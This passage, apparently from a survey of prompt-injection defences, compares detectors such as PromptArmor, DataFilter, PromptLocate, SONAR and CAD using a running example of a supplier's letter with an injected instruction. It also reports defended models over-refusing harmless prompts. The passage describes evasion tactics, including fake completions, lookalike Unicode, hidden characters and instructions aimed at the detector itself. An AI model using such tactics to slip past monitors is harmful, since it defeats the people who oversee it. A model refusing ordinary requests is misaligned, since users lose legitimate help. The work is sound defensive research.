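Suppose sentence 3 of the supplier's letter reads "Please allow three working days for delivery". Sentence 8, the injected instruction, also begins with "Please" and ends with "verified". In sentence 11, the supplier says that the warehouse has verified its stock. The detector identifies sentence 8 as the injection and copies it, but leaves out a comma.

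An exact search for the returned passage fails because the letter has a comma that the passage lacks. A search that ignores only differences in spacing fails too. Unless the code treats a failed search as a warning, sentence 8 still reaches the reading model, even though the detector found it.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *PromptArmor* that models' copies often differ from the original in spaces and punctuation. To find the passages to delete, their detector therefore builds a search pattern from the copy's words that allows any characters between them, so a missing comma doesn't prevent a match.

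However, such a pattern can match far too much of the letter. A search program starts at the earliest point where the pattern fits. The pattern's first word, "Please", occurs in sentence 3, and the gap after it may contain anything, so the match runs from there to the second word of the instruction in sentence 8 and beyond. Many programs also make each gap as long as possible by default, so the pattern's last word matches "verified" in sentence 11. Deleting the match removes nine of the letter's twelve sentences, including the delivery dates and the new bank details that the clerk ought to question.

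The returned text is one continuous stretch of *D*, so the guarantee still holds. A fraudster who knew the method could even choose the first and last words of the instruction so that the deletion removes something inconvenient. Allowing only spaces and punctuation in the gaps solves the problem. The program then rejects sentence 3 because "Please" is followed by "allow", not by the second word of the instruction. It also finds sentence 8 despite the missing comma.

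### Repeated passages and look-alike letters

A quotation does not identify a position if the same words occur twice. Suppose the letter contains "Please confirm by Friday" first about a delivery and later in the injected instruction. If the detector returns those four words and the code deletes the first occurrence, it removes the harmless sentence and leaves the injected one.

A prompt used to create training data in *Beyond Document Grounding* requires each quoted string to appear exactly once in the text. A detector could follow the same rule by extending each quotation until it is unique. But if an attacker writes the whole instruction twice, no quotation of the instruction alone is unique, and a strict check would discard a correct detection. Returning every occurrence is safer when a person will review the results, because they can ignore the extra one. If a program deletes the passages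 automatically, positions or line numbers are better because they distinguish the two occurrences.

Lookalike characters can also make an exact match fail. The Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а* look nearly identical but are different Unicode characters, so the match fails if the input contains the Cyrillic one and the model writes the Latin one in its copy. Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't help because it keeps the two distinct. An attacker could use such substitutions to make the check discard a correct detection. A model that returns numbers or token labels instead of copied text avoids this problem because it never has to reproduce the characters.

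*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment as invisible Unicode characters. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the reply contains a telltale sign. An exact copy of a passage also reproduces such characters, so the clerk may see a short, harmless quotation while the stored string contains a hidden instruction. If the clerk pasted the quotation into another assistant, the instruction would go with it. The detector should display invisible characters as visible symbols but leave the stored string unchanged so that the positions remain correct.

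### Returning what is suspect or what is relevant

A span-restricted program can be used in two opposite ways. A suspect-span detector returns the passages that look like injected instructions, and the reading model receives the rest. A relevant-span selector returns the passages that the user's task requires, and the reading model receives only those. MINE is a relevant-span selector because it keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question.

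If a suspect-span detector returns nothing for a contaminated document, the attack reaches the reading model. But an empty result is also correct for nearly every document. In the example of 10,000 letters, 10 of them contaminated, the detector should return nothing 9,990 times, so nobody can tell from an empty result whether the letter was clean or an attack fooled the detector.

If a relevant-span selector returns nothing, the reading model gets no text, so no injected instruction can reach it, but the user gets no answer either. An empty result is easier to notice here, because a request to summarise a letter should return something. But it is not always an error. In one task that Amar and colleagues studied, finding medical evidence for or against a claim, 37 per cent of the items had no relevant passage.

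Omitting some relevant passages is more dangerous than returning none, because the result looks complete. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its leaflet. Every passage is authentic, but a user could manipulate the model into leaving out the contraindications, the reasons some patients must not take the medicine. In their example, the leaflet is trustworthy and the user is the attacker. The author of an untrusted document could try the same thing, for instance by discouraging the selector from returning a passage about a cancellation fee.

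Selectors lose content even without an attacker. Ive and colleagues had three clinicians rate answers to the 96 questions on acute care. In one version, the model had to copy the smallest safe set of sentences and label each as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety. The clinicians found major omissions in 16.7 per cent of these answers. They found no major omissions in the line-number answers, but 29 per cent of those contained unnecessary material.

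A selector that copies more passages loses less content but gives an injected instruction more chances to reach the reading model. Ive and colleagues' models worked from trusted guidelines, so their results don't measure how often an injected instruction would get through.

How well relevance works as a defence also depends on what the user asks. If the clerk wants only the delivery dates from the supplier's letter, a good selector leaves out sentence 8 without having to recognise it as an attack. The attack fails, but the clerk never learns that the letter contained an instruction to an AI assistant, and so has no new reason to doubt the bank details when the next invoice arrives. If the clerk asks how to pay the supplier, the answer requires sentence 7, and the selector will probably return sentence 8 with it because both are about the same account.

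## How well do detectors find the injected passage?

Code can guarantee that a detector returns only text from the supplier's letter, but a model still has to pick out sentence 8. One measure of its success is the removal rate, the share of contaminated documents that no longer contain the injected instruction after code deletes whatever the detector returned. Overlap scores compare the returned words with the injected passage. If sentence 8 has 20 words and the detector returns 10 of them plus 5 words of sentence 9, precision is 10/15, recall is 10/20 and the F1 score is 0.57. The attack success rate after deletion also depends on the reading model, which may ignore an instruction that the detector missed.

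### Training a model to copy out the instruction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained small language models to copy out injected instructions. They made three copies of each of about 19,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and inserted an unrelated instruction at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Training gave extra weight to the instruction's first and last tokens so that the model would learn where the instruction starts and stops. Code then deleted from the document the longest stretch of text that also appeared in the model's copy.

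Chen and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that splits the document into sentences, runs a yes-or-no classifier on each and deletes those it flags. They trained both methods on SQuAD and tested them on 900 documents from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset whose texts are rougher web pages. The injected instructions promoted products, spread propaganda or sent readers to phishing links. The test covered five styles of attack, from a bare instruction to "fake completion", which makes it look as if the assistant has already answered the user. The table gives the lowest and highest removal rates across the five styles, in per cent.

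| Method and model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 61.7–94.3 | 42.3–91.1 | 94.7–100 |
| Copying, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 42.9–87.8 | 42.2–87.6 | 74.6–96.9 |
| Sentence by sentence, Qwen2 (1.5 billion) | 96.3–98.2 | 94.7–98.1 | 96.7–98.9 |
| Sentence by sentence, DeBERTa (a small classifier) | 79.9–100 | 97.2–100 | 82.7–100 |

Copying worked well only with Qwen2, and only when the injection was at the end of a document. Fake completion caused most of the lowest figures. Chen and colleagues had trained their models only on bare instructions, and they report that both methods perform poorly on this style. The removal rate may also be too high, because it measures only whether the injected instruction is still in the document. A method that deleted half of the instruction would apparently pass.

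These differences affect how often attacks succeed against the model reading the document. With no defence, fake completion at the end of a document succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Copying cut this to 2.4 per cent and sentence-by-sentence deletion to 16.9 per cent. In the middle of a document, deletion did better, and attacks succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time compared with 43.9 per cent for copying. An attacker who knows which method is in use can put the injection where that method works worst, so each method should be judged by its worst position.

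The copying models were also trained without any clean documents, so they never learned to return nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore put a classifier in front of them to decide whether a document needs cleaning. A DeBERTa classifier trained on SQuAD passages flagged no clean SQuAD passages but 12.4 per cent of clean TriviaQA pages, and a small Qwen2 classifier flagged 27.3 per cent of those pages. The resulting deletions changed the reading model's accuracy on the questions by less than a quarter of a percentage point, because they rarely removed text it needed.

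### Asking a general-purpose model

PromptArmor prompts an ordinary commercial model, with no added training, to say whether a text contains a prompt injection and, if so, to copy it out for deletion. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a simulation in which an agent pays bills, books travel and handles office messages while attackers plant instructions in the data it retrieves. The test has 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. They tried four wordings of each attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

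With GPT-4.1 as the agent and no defence, attacks succeeded in 54.53 per cent of the combinations. When GPT-4.1 was also used as the detector, none succeeded. The detector missed 0.13 per cent of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.56 per cent of the clean data. So a model that often follows injected instructions while doing a user's task can still find nearly all of them when asked to, at least when the attacks are not aimed at the detector.

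The result depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60 per cent of contaminated data. After Shi and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, it missed 16 per cent, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06 to 11 per cent. The smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) flagged 63 per cent of clean data. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76 per cent of contaminated data instead. The 32-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-4.1. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues had earlier asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to judge documents directly, it flagged 76 per cent of the clean TriviaQA pages.

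Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with a program that rewrites attacks and keeps the versions that work. These attacks succeeded 0.34 per cent of the time against PromptArmor, but only 37 per cent of the time against an agent with no defence, compared with 54.53 per cent for the four fixed wordings. This is a mild test, because the rewritten attacks were only slightly harder to detect and much less effective.

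### A filter that rewrites the whole document

DataFilter removes injected instructions by reproducing the document without them. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this, given the document and the user's request. It is not a span-restricted detector, because it generates all the text passed to the reading model and is not limited to words from the document.

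After deleting an injection, early versions of the filter sometimes made up an ending for the document instead of copying what remained. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a text that stops abruptly can lead them to invent more. Wang and colleagues therefore cut a third or a half off the end of some training documents, emptied others, and trained the filter to stop where the document stopped. Another fault made the filter copy the same text endlessly, which they fixed by adding a special token to mark the end of the cleaned data.

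Wang and colleagues do not describe this check, but a designer could add ordinary code that accepts the filter's output only if deleting text from the original could produce it. This would rule out invented endings, but a deletion could still join two halves of a sentence into a new claim.

Seeing the user's request helped the filter tell attacks from harmless instructions. A version trained without the request let no AgentDojo attack through, but it did so by deleting every sentence that read like an instruction. Some of these are sentences a user may well want the agent to read, such as the to-do list in one AgentDojo email. With the request as context, the filter let through at most 1.2 per cent of attacks of any one type. When there was no attack, the agent, GPT-4o, completed 79.4 per cent of its tasks with this filter and 81.4 per cent without it. With PromptArmor it completed 72.2 per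 cent, because PromptArmor sometimes deleted harmless text.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two methods on 1,000 of the items that Zverev and colleagues built around harmless extra requests, such as the one about a group of crows. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the reading model, PromptArmor let through 2.1 per cent of attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions, 21.9 per cent of bare requests and 58.5 per cent of attacks that imitated several finished exchanges. DataFilter let through between 2.4 and 4.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that PromptArmor depends on GPT-4.1 already knowing a style of attack. The requests may also have looked innocent because their content was harmless. PromptArmor's code was not public, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild it with a prompt of their own, which weakens the comparison.

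### Cutting the document into pieces

Sentence-by-sentence deletion depends on the injected instruction filling whole sentences, each suspicious on its own. An attacker can get around this by putting the instruction inside a harmless sentence or spreading it over several. Jia and colleagues designed PromptLocate, a three-step method, for these cases.

1. It cuts the text into pieces. Within each sentence, it compares the embedding of each word with that of the next, and makes a cut wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. The aim is to separate the attacker's words from their neighbours even in mid-sentence.
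2. It looks for pieces that contain instructions. It tests the opening stretch of the document, from the first piece up to some later one, and finds the shortest stretch that a detector flags. The last piece of that stretch is the suspect. PromptLocate sets it aside and repeats the search until the detector passes the remaining text.
3. It looks for text that belongs to the attack but contains no instruction, such as a false statement for the reading model to repeat.

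The detector in step 2 is a version of DataSentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it. A binary search needs at most four tests per round for a text of twelve pieces. The search works properly only if extending a flagged stretch of text always produces another flagged stretch. An imperfect detector does not guarantee this.

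Step 3 relies on the order of the text. Planted data usually follows the instruction and fits badly with what comes after it. Let *X* be the text between the instruction and some later point, *R* the text from there to the next suspicious piece, and *C* the user's request together with the clean text so far. The score for that point is

score = log P(*R* | *C*) − log P(*R* | *C* + *X*)

where P is the probability that a small language model, GPT-2, gives to *R* after reading the text on the right of the bar. A positive score means that *X* makes the following text less likely. PromptLocate deletes the shortest *X* that has a positive score and whose removal satisfies the detector. If there is none, it deletes everything up to the next suspicious piece. Suppose sentence 9 of the supplier's letter contained a made-up confirmation from the bank for the assistant to repeat. A detector of instructions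 would pass it, but the delivery dates in sentence 10 would be a less likely continuation after sentence 9 than without it.

Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark in which seven language tasks each serve as both the user's task and the attacker's. Against seven kinds of attack, the average overlap between the text PromptLocate found and the true injected text, measured much like the F1 score above, was 0.94 to 0.98. On AgentDojo the overlap ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across the four settings, and at most 6 per cent of attacks succeeded after the text it found was deleted. In the Slack setting PromptLocate recovered only 73 per cent of the injected words, yet attack success fell from 92 to 5 per cent, so deleting the critical part of an instruction can be enough to stop it from working.

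The three steps compensate for a poor detector. The standard DataSentinel missed 81 per cent of contaminated pieces when it tested them one at a time, and the version that Jia and colleagues retrained on fragments still missed 63 per cent. Testing pieces in groups raised the overlap score from 0.55 to 0.92 with the standard version, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 with the retrained one. Leaving out step 3 lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.89.

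The benefit of searching groups is clearer in a test with product reviews. For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues split one injected instruction and its data across three consecutive reviews, placed among seven honest ones. The retrained detector, applied to each review separately, missed 32 per cent of the malicious reviews and flagged 44 per cent of the honest ones. The group search and step 3 reduced these rates to 2 and 1 per cent.

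Eight adaptive attacks, aimed at individual steps, lowered the overlap score to 0.86 at worst. The two most effective were reversing the order of instruction and data and mixing clean text into the planted data, as expected from the assumptions of step 3. Attack success after deletion hardly changed. All of these tests started from documents that Jia and colleagues knew were contaminated, so they do not show how much PromptLocate would delete from a clean document. PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics processor.

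### Sentences that do not fit

Two methods from 2026 evaluate each sentence by how it relates to the user's request and the rest of the document. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, which uses a natural language inference model. Such a model takes two sentences and outputs only the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, so an injected instruction cannot make it write anything.

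For a request *I* and a sentence *S*, SONAR computes two numbers. The alignment *a* is the probability that *I* implies *S* minus the probability that *I* contradicts *S*. The contradiction *c* is the probability that *S* contradicts *I*. A factual sentence about delivery dates should score near zero on both, while an attempt to cancel the user's request should have a low *a* and a high *c*. The suspicion score is

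*q* = z(*c*) + z(−*a*)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average for that document. SONAR selects sentences whose *q* lies at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average *q*. A separate check selects sentences that read like commands. SONAR then extends the selection to neighbouring sentences that fit the request badly or are closely linked to those already selected.

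SONAR compares sentences within a document, which makes it sensitive to small differences. If eleven of the twelve sentences in the supplier's letter have identical scores and sentence 8 differs on both measures, sentence 8 gets a *q* of 6.6, above the threshold of 3, however small the difference is. But if four sentences stand out equally, each gets a *q* of 2.8 and none reaches the threshold, though the check for commands may still catch them. This weakness matters for a letter like the supplier's because one person wrote all of it and could make several sentences equally strange.

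Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on AlpacaFarm, a set of 208 requests with accompanying text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, no more than 1.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Without the steps that extend the selection beyond the most suspicious sentence, 25.5 per cent of attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions succeeded. On BIPIA, a benchmark with emails, articles and program code, an average of 4.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. On its code tasks, the figure was 15 per cent, compared with 36.5 per cent for the next best defence.

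SONAR always deletes something from a clean document of more than one sentence. If no sentence stands out, it removes the one with the highest score, in case the attack is very subtle. In this form, it could therefore never classify such a letter as clean. Datta and colleagues found that these deletions lowered the share of clean requests that the reading model handled properly by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. They checked whether the model did the right task and deliberately did not check whether the facts in its answer were correct, so a summary of the clerk's letter that lacked the delivery date might pass.

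The second method is a small classifier called CAD, for context-aware detection, which Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) present in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. For a sentence *s* in a document *D* that the agent retrieved for a request *q*, CAD uses an embedding model φ to compute φ(*s*) and the difference

φ(*q* + *D*) − φ(*q* + *D* without *s*)

The difference measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole document. A small neural network uses both results to estimate whether the sentence is malicious. In the supplier's letter, a sentence about the warehouse should shift the letter's meaning only slightly, and sentence 8 should shift it in an unusual direction.

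Liu and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 sentences, mostly from artificial documents that a language model wrote after seeing examples from three AgentDojo settings. On those three settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, CAD stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks. Adaptive attacks, in which a Gemini model rewrote each injection six times using the outcome of each attempt as feedback, succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time. The similarity between the training examples and the test probably helped. A fairer test is AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. On AgentDyn, 3.5 per cent of standard attacks and 8.6 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. With no attack, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of its tasks with CAD and 46.7 per cent without it.

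When Liu and colleagues removed the surrounding text from the calculation, the completion rate on AgentDyn fell to 16.7 per cent because the classifier deleted much more. The change made little difference on AgentDojo, so a test on simple tasks would not have shown this effect.

They also trained versions of the network on paraphrased attacks. With paraphrases making up 1 per cent of the effective training mix, adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 50.5 per cent of its tasks, down from 57.6. At 5 per cent, no adaptive attack succeeded, and completion fell to 41.7 per cent. On AgentDyn, the agent completed only 3.3 per cent of its tasks with the 5 per cent version. Whether a setting is usable can therefore depend on the kind of document.

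### Labelling tokens by attention

Methods that label individual tokens can remove an instruction from the middle of a useful sentence. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this using the attention links between tokens, which AlignSentinel also uses.

PISanitizer tells an open model to follow any instructions in the document, which other defences try to prevent, and lets it produce a single token. If the document contains an instruction, that token should attend heavily to the instruction's words. PISanitizer then deletes the tokens with high attention, considering neighbouring tokens together because an instruction is normally a continuous stretch of text. This takes about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens.

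Geng and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma for the attacker, because an instruction that is better at making models obey also attracts more attention, which makes it easier to find. They report attack success rates close to zero after cleaning. Their argument assumes that the cleaning model and the reading model respond to the same instructions. An instruction that only the reading model understands or obeys might attract little attention during cleaning.

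They also assume that documents normally contain no instructions, which is not true of invoices. There is no particular reason to expect the method to find a planted fact, because such a fact contains no instruction for the model to follow.

### Keeping what the question needs

MINE, by Phan and colleagues, is a relevance filter that does not look for attacks. On long documents, it held attack success to at most 3.31 per cent when the attackers did not know its settings, compared with 23.2 per cent for the adaptive attack.

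This design benefits from long documents, whereas Geng and colleagues find that existing detectors do worse on them because an instruction makes up only a tiny share of the text. A relevance filter that keeps 5 passages out of 100 would drop a randomly chosen passage 95 per cent of the time without recognising any attack. But attackers can write about the subject of the question, which makes the filter more likely to keep their passage, so it is unsurprising that attacks succeed more often when the attacker is informed.

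A request for a summary of the whole letter also weakens the filter, because every sentence is then relevant to some degree.

### Why one method gets such different scores

Several teams have rerun each other's methods, with very different results. PromptArmor let through no attacks in the main test by its developers, Shi and colleagues. It let through at most 2.5 per cent of any one type of attack when Wang and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, but 100 per cent of one type when Datta and colleagues ran it on OpenPromptInjection. The detector model probably explains much of the last result. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while Datta and colleagues say their version used a model with 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues had found many misses at that size.

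PromptLocate's scores are harder to reconcile. On AgentDojo, Jia and colleagues reported attack success rates of 0 to 6 per cent after deletion, but Liu and colleagues measured 43.8 per cent. The first test used GPT-4o as the agent and the second used GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the two agents were similarly vulnerable in two of the three settings that both teams used, with attack success rates of 65 and 64 per cent in banking and 54 and 44 per cent in travel. The choice of agent alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap. PromptLocate may do much better when a document is already known to be contaminated, as in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

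Detector performance also depends on the type of document. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method was trained on encyclopaedia-style passages. On AgentDojo, which contains transactions, messages and bookings, 53.8 per cent of attacks still succeeded with the classifier in place, only slightly fewer than the 59.6 per cent with no defence. Datta and colleagues found that PromptLocate did well on AlpacaFarm and OpenPromptInjection but poorly on BIPIA, whose tasks are less like its detector's training data.

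Researchers also count successes differently. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of four wordings works, while Wang and colleagues report each wording separately on AgentDojo. Jia and colleagues average how well the reading model performs the attacker's task, which can give credit for coincidences. When the user and the attacker both want a text classified as positive or negative, a wrong answer to the user's task may also be the right answer to the attacker's. Even perfectly deleting the injected passage left a score of 0.06 in that case. Datta and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model carries it out anywhere in its answer, because they found that earlier tests checked only the beginning.

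Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than standard ones against PromptLocate (21.0 compared with 43.8 per cent) and against sentence-by-sentence deletion (22.9 compared with 53.8 per cent). An attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Against DataFilter, adaptive attacks succeeded more often, as expected (33.8 compared with 12.8 per cent). Wang and colleagues also tried a much stronger attack, in which a frontier model given full details of the defence improved its attack texts over many generations. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time against DataFilter, 93 per cent against PromptArmor and 100 per cent against an undefended agent.

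Each team behind these comparisons included its own method, and that method came out best overall. The figures may still be right, but developers know how to set up their own method and may run a rival's with the wrong prompt, model or kind of document. A company choosing a detector would learn more from testing detectors on a few hundred of its own letters, with instructions injected in different places and styles, than from the published averages.

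For each method, the table gives the highest attack success rate reported above, in per cent, and the kind of passage the method's design makes it most likely to miss.

| Method | Developers' own tests | Another team's tests | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by a trained model | 43.9 | None | Unfamiliar styles in the middle of a document |
| Sentence by sentence | 16.9 | 53.8 | Instructions spread over several sentences |
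| PromptArmor | 0.34 | 100 | Harmless-looking requests, especially with a weak detector model |
| DataFilter | 83 | 33.8 | Instructions that pose as a step in the user's task |
| PromptLocate | 6 | 43.8 | Planted data that comes before the instruction or blends with the text |
| SONAR | 15 | None | Attacks that make up a large part of the document |
| CAD | 8.6 | None | Instructions that fit the request and the surrounding text |
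| PISanitizer | Close to 0 | None | False facts that contain no instruction |
| MINE | 23.2 | None | Instructions about the subject of the question |

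## What if the instruction is aimed at the detector itself?

Most of the attacks behind these figures were aimed at the reading model and contained nothing about the detector's task. A fraudster who suspects that the company checks its post could add a line addressed to the detector in the supplier's letter, claiming, for example, that another system has already cleared the letter.

Attackers already write instructions aimed at detectors. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), Cloudflare reports finding scripts in March 2026 with text addressed to the AI models that check code for abuse. Adding similar text to known malicious scripts lowered one model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent.

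### The weakness the detector looks for

A detector built on an instruction-following model receives its task in the same sequence of tokens as the letter. A sentence in the letter can therefore change how the model does the detection task, just as it can change a summary.

The detector may be more exposed than a summariser in one respect, because it has to interpret sentence 8 to judge it, while a summariser can skip the sentence as irrelevant. But the detector's operator has warned it to expect attacks, and it has no mailbox or payment tools for an attacker to misuse. The argument shows that an attacker could in principle hijack any detector of this kind, but only tests can determine how often that happens.

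### What a hijacked detector can still return

The check against the reference text stops a hijacked detector from passing on sentences that the letter doesn't contain, but several harmful outputs still get through.

The detector can return an empty list without breaking the rule, which requires only that every returned pair of positions lie inside the letter.

It can also return harmless passages, such as the delivery dates, and leave out sentence 8. A clerk who reviews the spans will see an ordinary sentence and probably take it for another false alarm.

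An instruction aimed at the detector can also make it return only part of the injection. PromptLocate disabled most attacks in one setting by deleting 73 per cent of the injected words, but those attackers did not control which words remained. An attacker who influences the detector may be able to keep the words the attack needs.

For these reasons the restriction cannot raise recall, the share of the injected passage that the detector finds. Let *A* be the set of positions that the injected passage occupies, *R* the positions that the model proposes, and *R*′ the positions left after the check. The check only removes things, so *R*′ is a subset of *R*, and

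|*A* ∩ *R*′| / |*A*| ≤ |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|

A forgiving match can rescue a sentence that the model miscopied, but no match can rescue one that the model never proposed.

A designer could require the detector to return at least one span. The company would then lose a passage from each of the 9,990 clean letters in the earlier example, and a hijacked detector could satisfy the rule by returning the delivery dates.

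Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of contaminated letters when nobody targets it. If 30 of 100 contaminated letters carry a line that hijacks it, it misses those 30 and another 14 of the remaining 70. Its false negative rate rises to 44 per cent, and the rate would be the same if the detector wrote free text.

### A hijackable model can still detect

PromptArmor provides the best evidence that the shared weakness may matter less than the argument suggests. Attackers could steer GPT-4.1 in about 55 per cent of cases when it acted as an agent, but the same model missed almost no injections when it acted as a detector. Shi and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers thought simply prompting an ordinary model would not work because they had relied on older models and careless prompts.

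The two results are compatible because the model does a different job each time. The injected instruction looks like part of the work to an agent that is paying a bill. The detector's job is to classify the same words, and it cannot transfer money, so an instruction to do so gives it little to act on.

GPT-4.1 might also have seen the AgentDojo benchmark in training and recognised the attacks. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving the model the beginnings of the benchmark's texts and comparing its continuations with the originals. Only 3.5 per cent of the continuations were similar enough to suggest memorisation. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before the benchmark existed, also caught most of the contaminated data once its prompt defined prompt injection.

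However, the four standard wordings in the main test all aim at agents, so the result reveals little about instructions written for the detector.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adjust

A set of attacks collected before a defence existed cannot include attacks designed for that defence. Anthropic similarly warns, in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5's tests (the model's system card), that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar patterns and still fall for new ones.

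Besides their four standard wordings, Shi and colleagues tested attacks rewritten by a program called AgentVigil. It tuned the attacks on agents with no defence, where they succeeded 70.48 per cent of the time. The detector missed 4.86 per cent of the data contaminated with these attacks, compared with 0.13 per cent for the standard wordings. No attack succeeded with PromptArmor in place, so the attacks it missed presumably did not work on the agent. Still, the miss rate rose 37-fold even though the attacks had not been tuned against the detector, which suggests that the 0.13 per cent rate depended partly on the choice of wordings.

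Almost none of the program's attacks succeeded when it tuned them with PromptArmor switched on, but the program learns from its successes, so it had very little to learn from. In the test by DataFilter's developers, the frontier model knew the details of the defence and could plan its attacks, and it nearly always beat their rebuilt PromptArmor. GPT-4.1's score as a detector is therefore good evidence of how it handles attackers who don't know or care that a detector exists, but poor evidence of how it handles attackers who know about it and try to get past it.

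### Known-answer detection

Some designers have tried to use the shared weakness to detect injections, an approach called known-answer detection. DataSentinel, for example, asks the model to repeat a secret word. Its developers trained the model to be easier to divert than usual, so that even a weak injection would stop it from repeating the word.

DataSentinel did almost perfectly on existing attacks in its developers' tests. In the PromptArmor paper, Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and found that it flagged only 0.10 per cent of clean data but missed 48.78 per cent of contaminated data. Attacks still succeeded in 38.63 per cent of cases, compared with 54.53 per cent with no defence. DataSentinel may have done worse because AgentDojo's bank transactions and office messages differ from the texts it had learned from. That is more likely than unfair treatment of a rival, since three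 of DataSentinel's five developers also worked on the PromptArmor paper.

Those attacks were not designed to beat DataSentinel. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* reports detection rates as low as 1.5 per cent against attackers who know the scheme. It also identifies a structural flaw, which is that the detection instruction and the untrusted text share one context with nothing to isolate them.

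Known-answer detection gives a yes or no, but a detector that returns only verbatim spans can inherit its errors. If PromptLocate's version of DataSentinel classifies the whole letter as clean, PromptLocate doesn't search it and returns no spans.

### Two checks with one blind spot

An attack that fools the detector may still fail on the reading model, and a company could also add a second model to check the first. How much either helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same letters. If the detector misses a share *m* of the contaminated letters and the reading model would obey a share *h*, the share that gets through both is *m* × *h* when the failures are independent, and the smaller of *m* and *h* when they overlap as much as possible. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 50 contaminated letters and the reading model would obey 10. About 2 letters do harm if the failures are independent,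 and all 10 do if both models fail on the same letters.

There is evidence that failures can coincide when several copies of one model share the work. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested teams in which the same model served as a planner, an executor that carries out the plan, and a critic that checks whether the plan still serves the user's goal. The planner's input contained planted text. With GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, the attacked plans differed from the originals by 45 to 77 per cent, measured by how many steps had to change. The critic still approved at least 95 per cent of them, although two judges built on other models rated the same plans as further from the user's goal. Checking each plan against one from a different model caught more attacks than same-model checks in 15 of 16 comparisons.

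Wang concludes that checks by the same model provide no security, which goes too far. The paper counts an attack as successful when the critic objects to the plan. GPT-5's "attack success rate" of 68 per cent, the highest in the study, therefore means that GPT-5 as critic objected in 68 per cent of the runs in which an attack had reached GPT-5 as planner. In the PromptArmor tests, GPT-4.1 also caught nearly all the attacks that could steer it. Moreover, Wang's critic judged finished plans, while a detector reads the attacker's text directly. The sensible conclusion is only that a same-model check can fail on exactly the cases where it is needed, and that nobody will notice the failure from its reports.

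A detector from another company is a better choice, though its failures may not be independent either. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a competition in which people tried to hijack many companies' models. It found that some families of attacks often worked across models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not vice versa.

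This pattern is a problem for the common practice of saving money by putting a small, cheap detector in front of a strong reading model, because an attack that can steer the strong model may well steer the small one too. However, the competition tested agents, and PromptArmor's results show that a model's performance as an agent can be a poor predictor of its performance as a detector.

### What training on known attacks teaches

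Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks instead of relying on its general abilities. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) examines what such training teaches. The researchers tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two existing methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to resist injections. Every test input was harmless, and the researchers changed one superficial feature at a time.

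The first feature was position. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Llama trained with StruQ refused the first question 6 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 and 4 per cent for the original model. Its accuracy on the second question was 5 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the original. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1 per cent of first questions and 89.6 per cent of second ones, while Llama trained with SecAlign refused 3.5 and 34 per cent.

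Adding a single word that is common in attacks to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, while an unrelated technical term had no such effect. Accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent on subjects missing from the training data.

Li and colleagues explain this by the attack examples that developers train on, which look too much alike. Let *x* be a prompt, *z* its label in the training data (harmless or attack), and φ(*x*) a surface feature such as the position of a passage. Training goes wrong when

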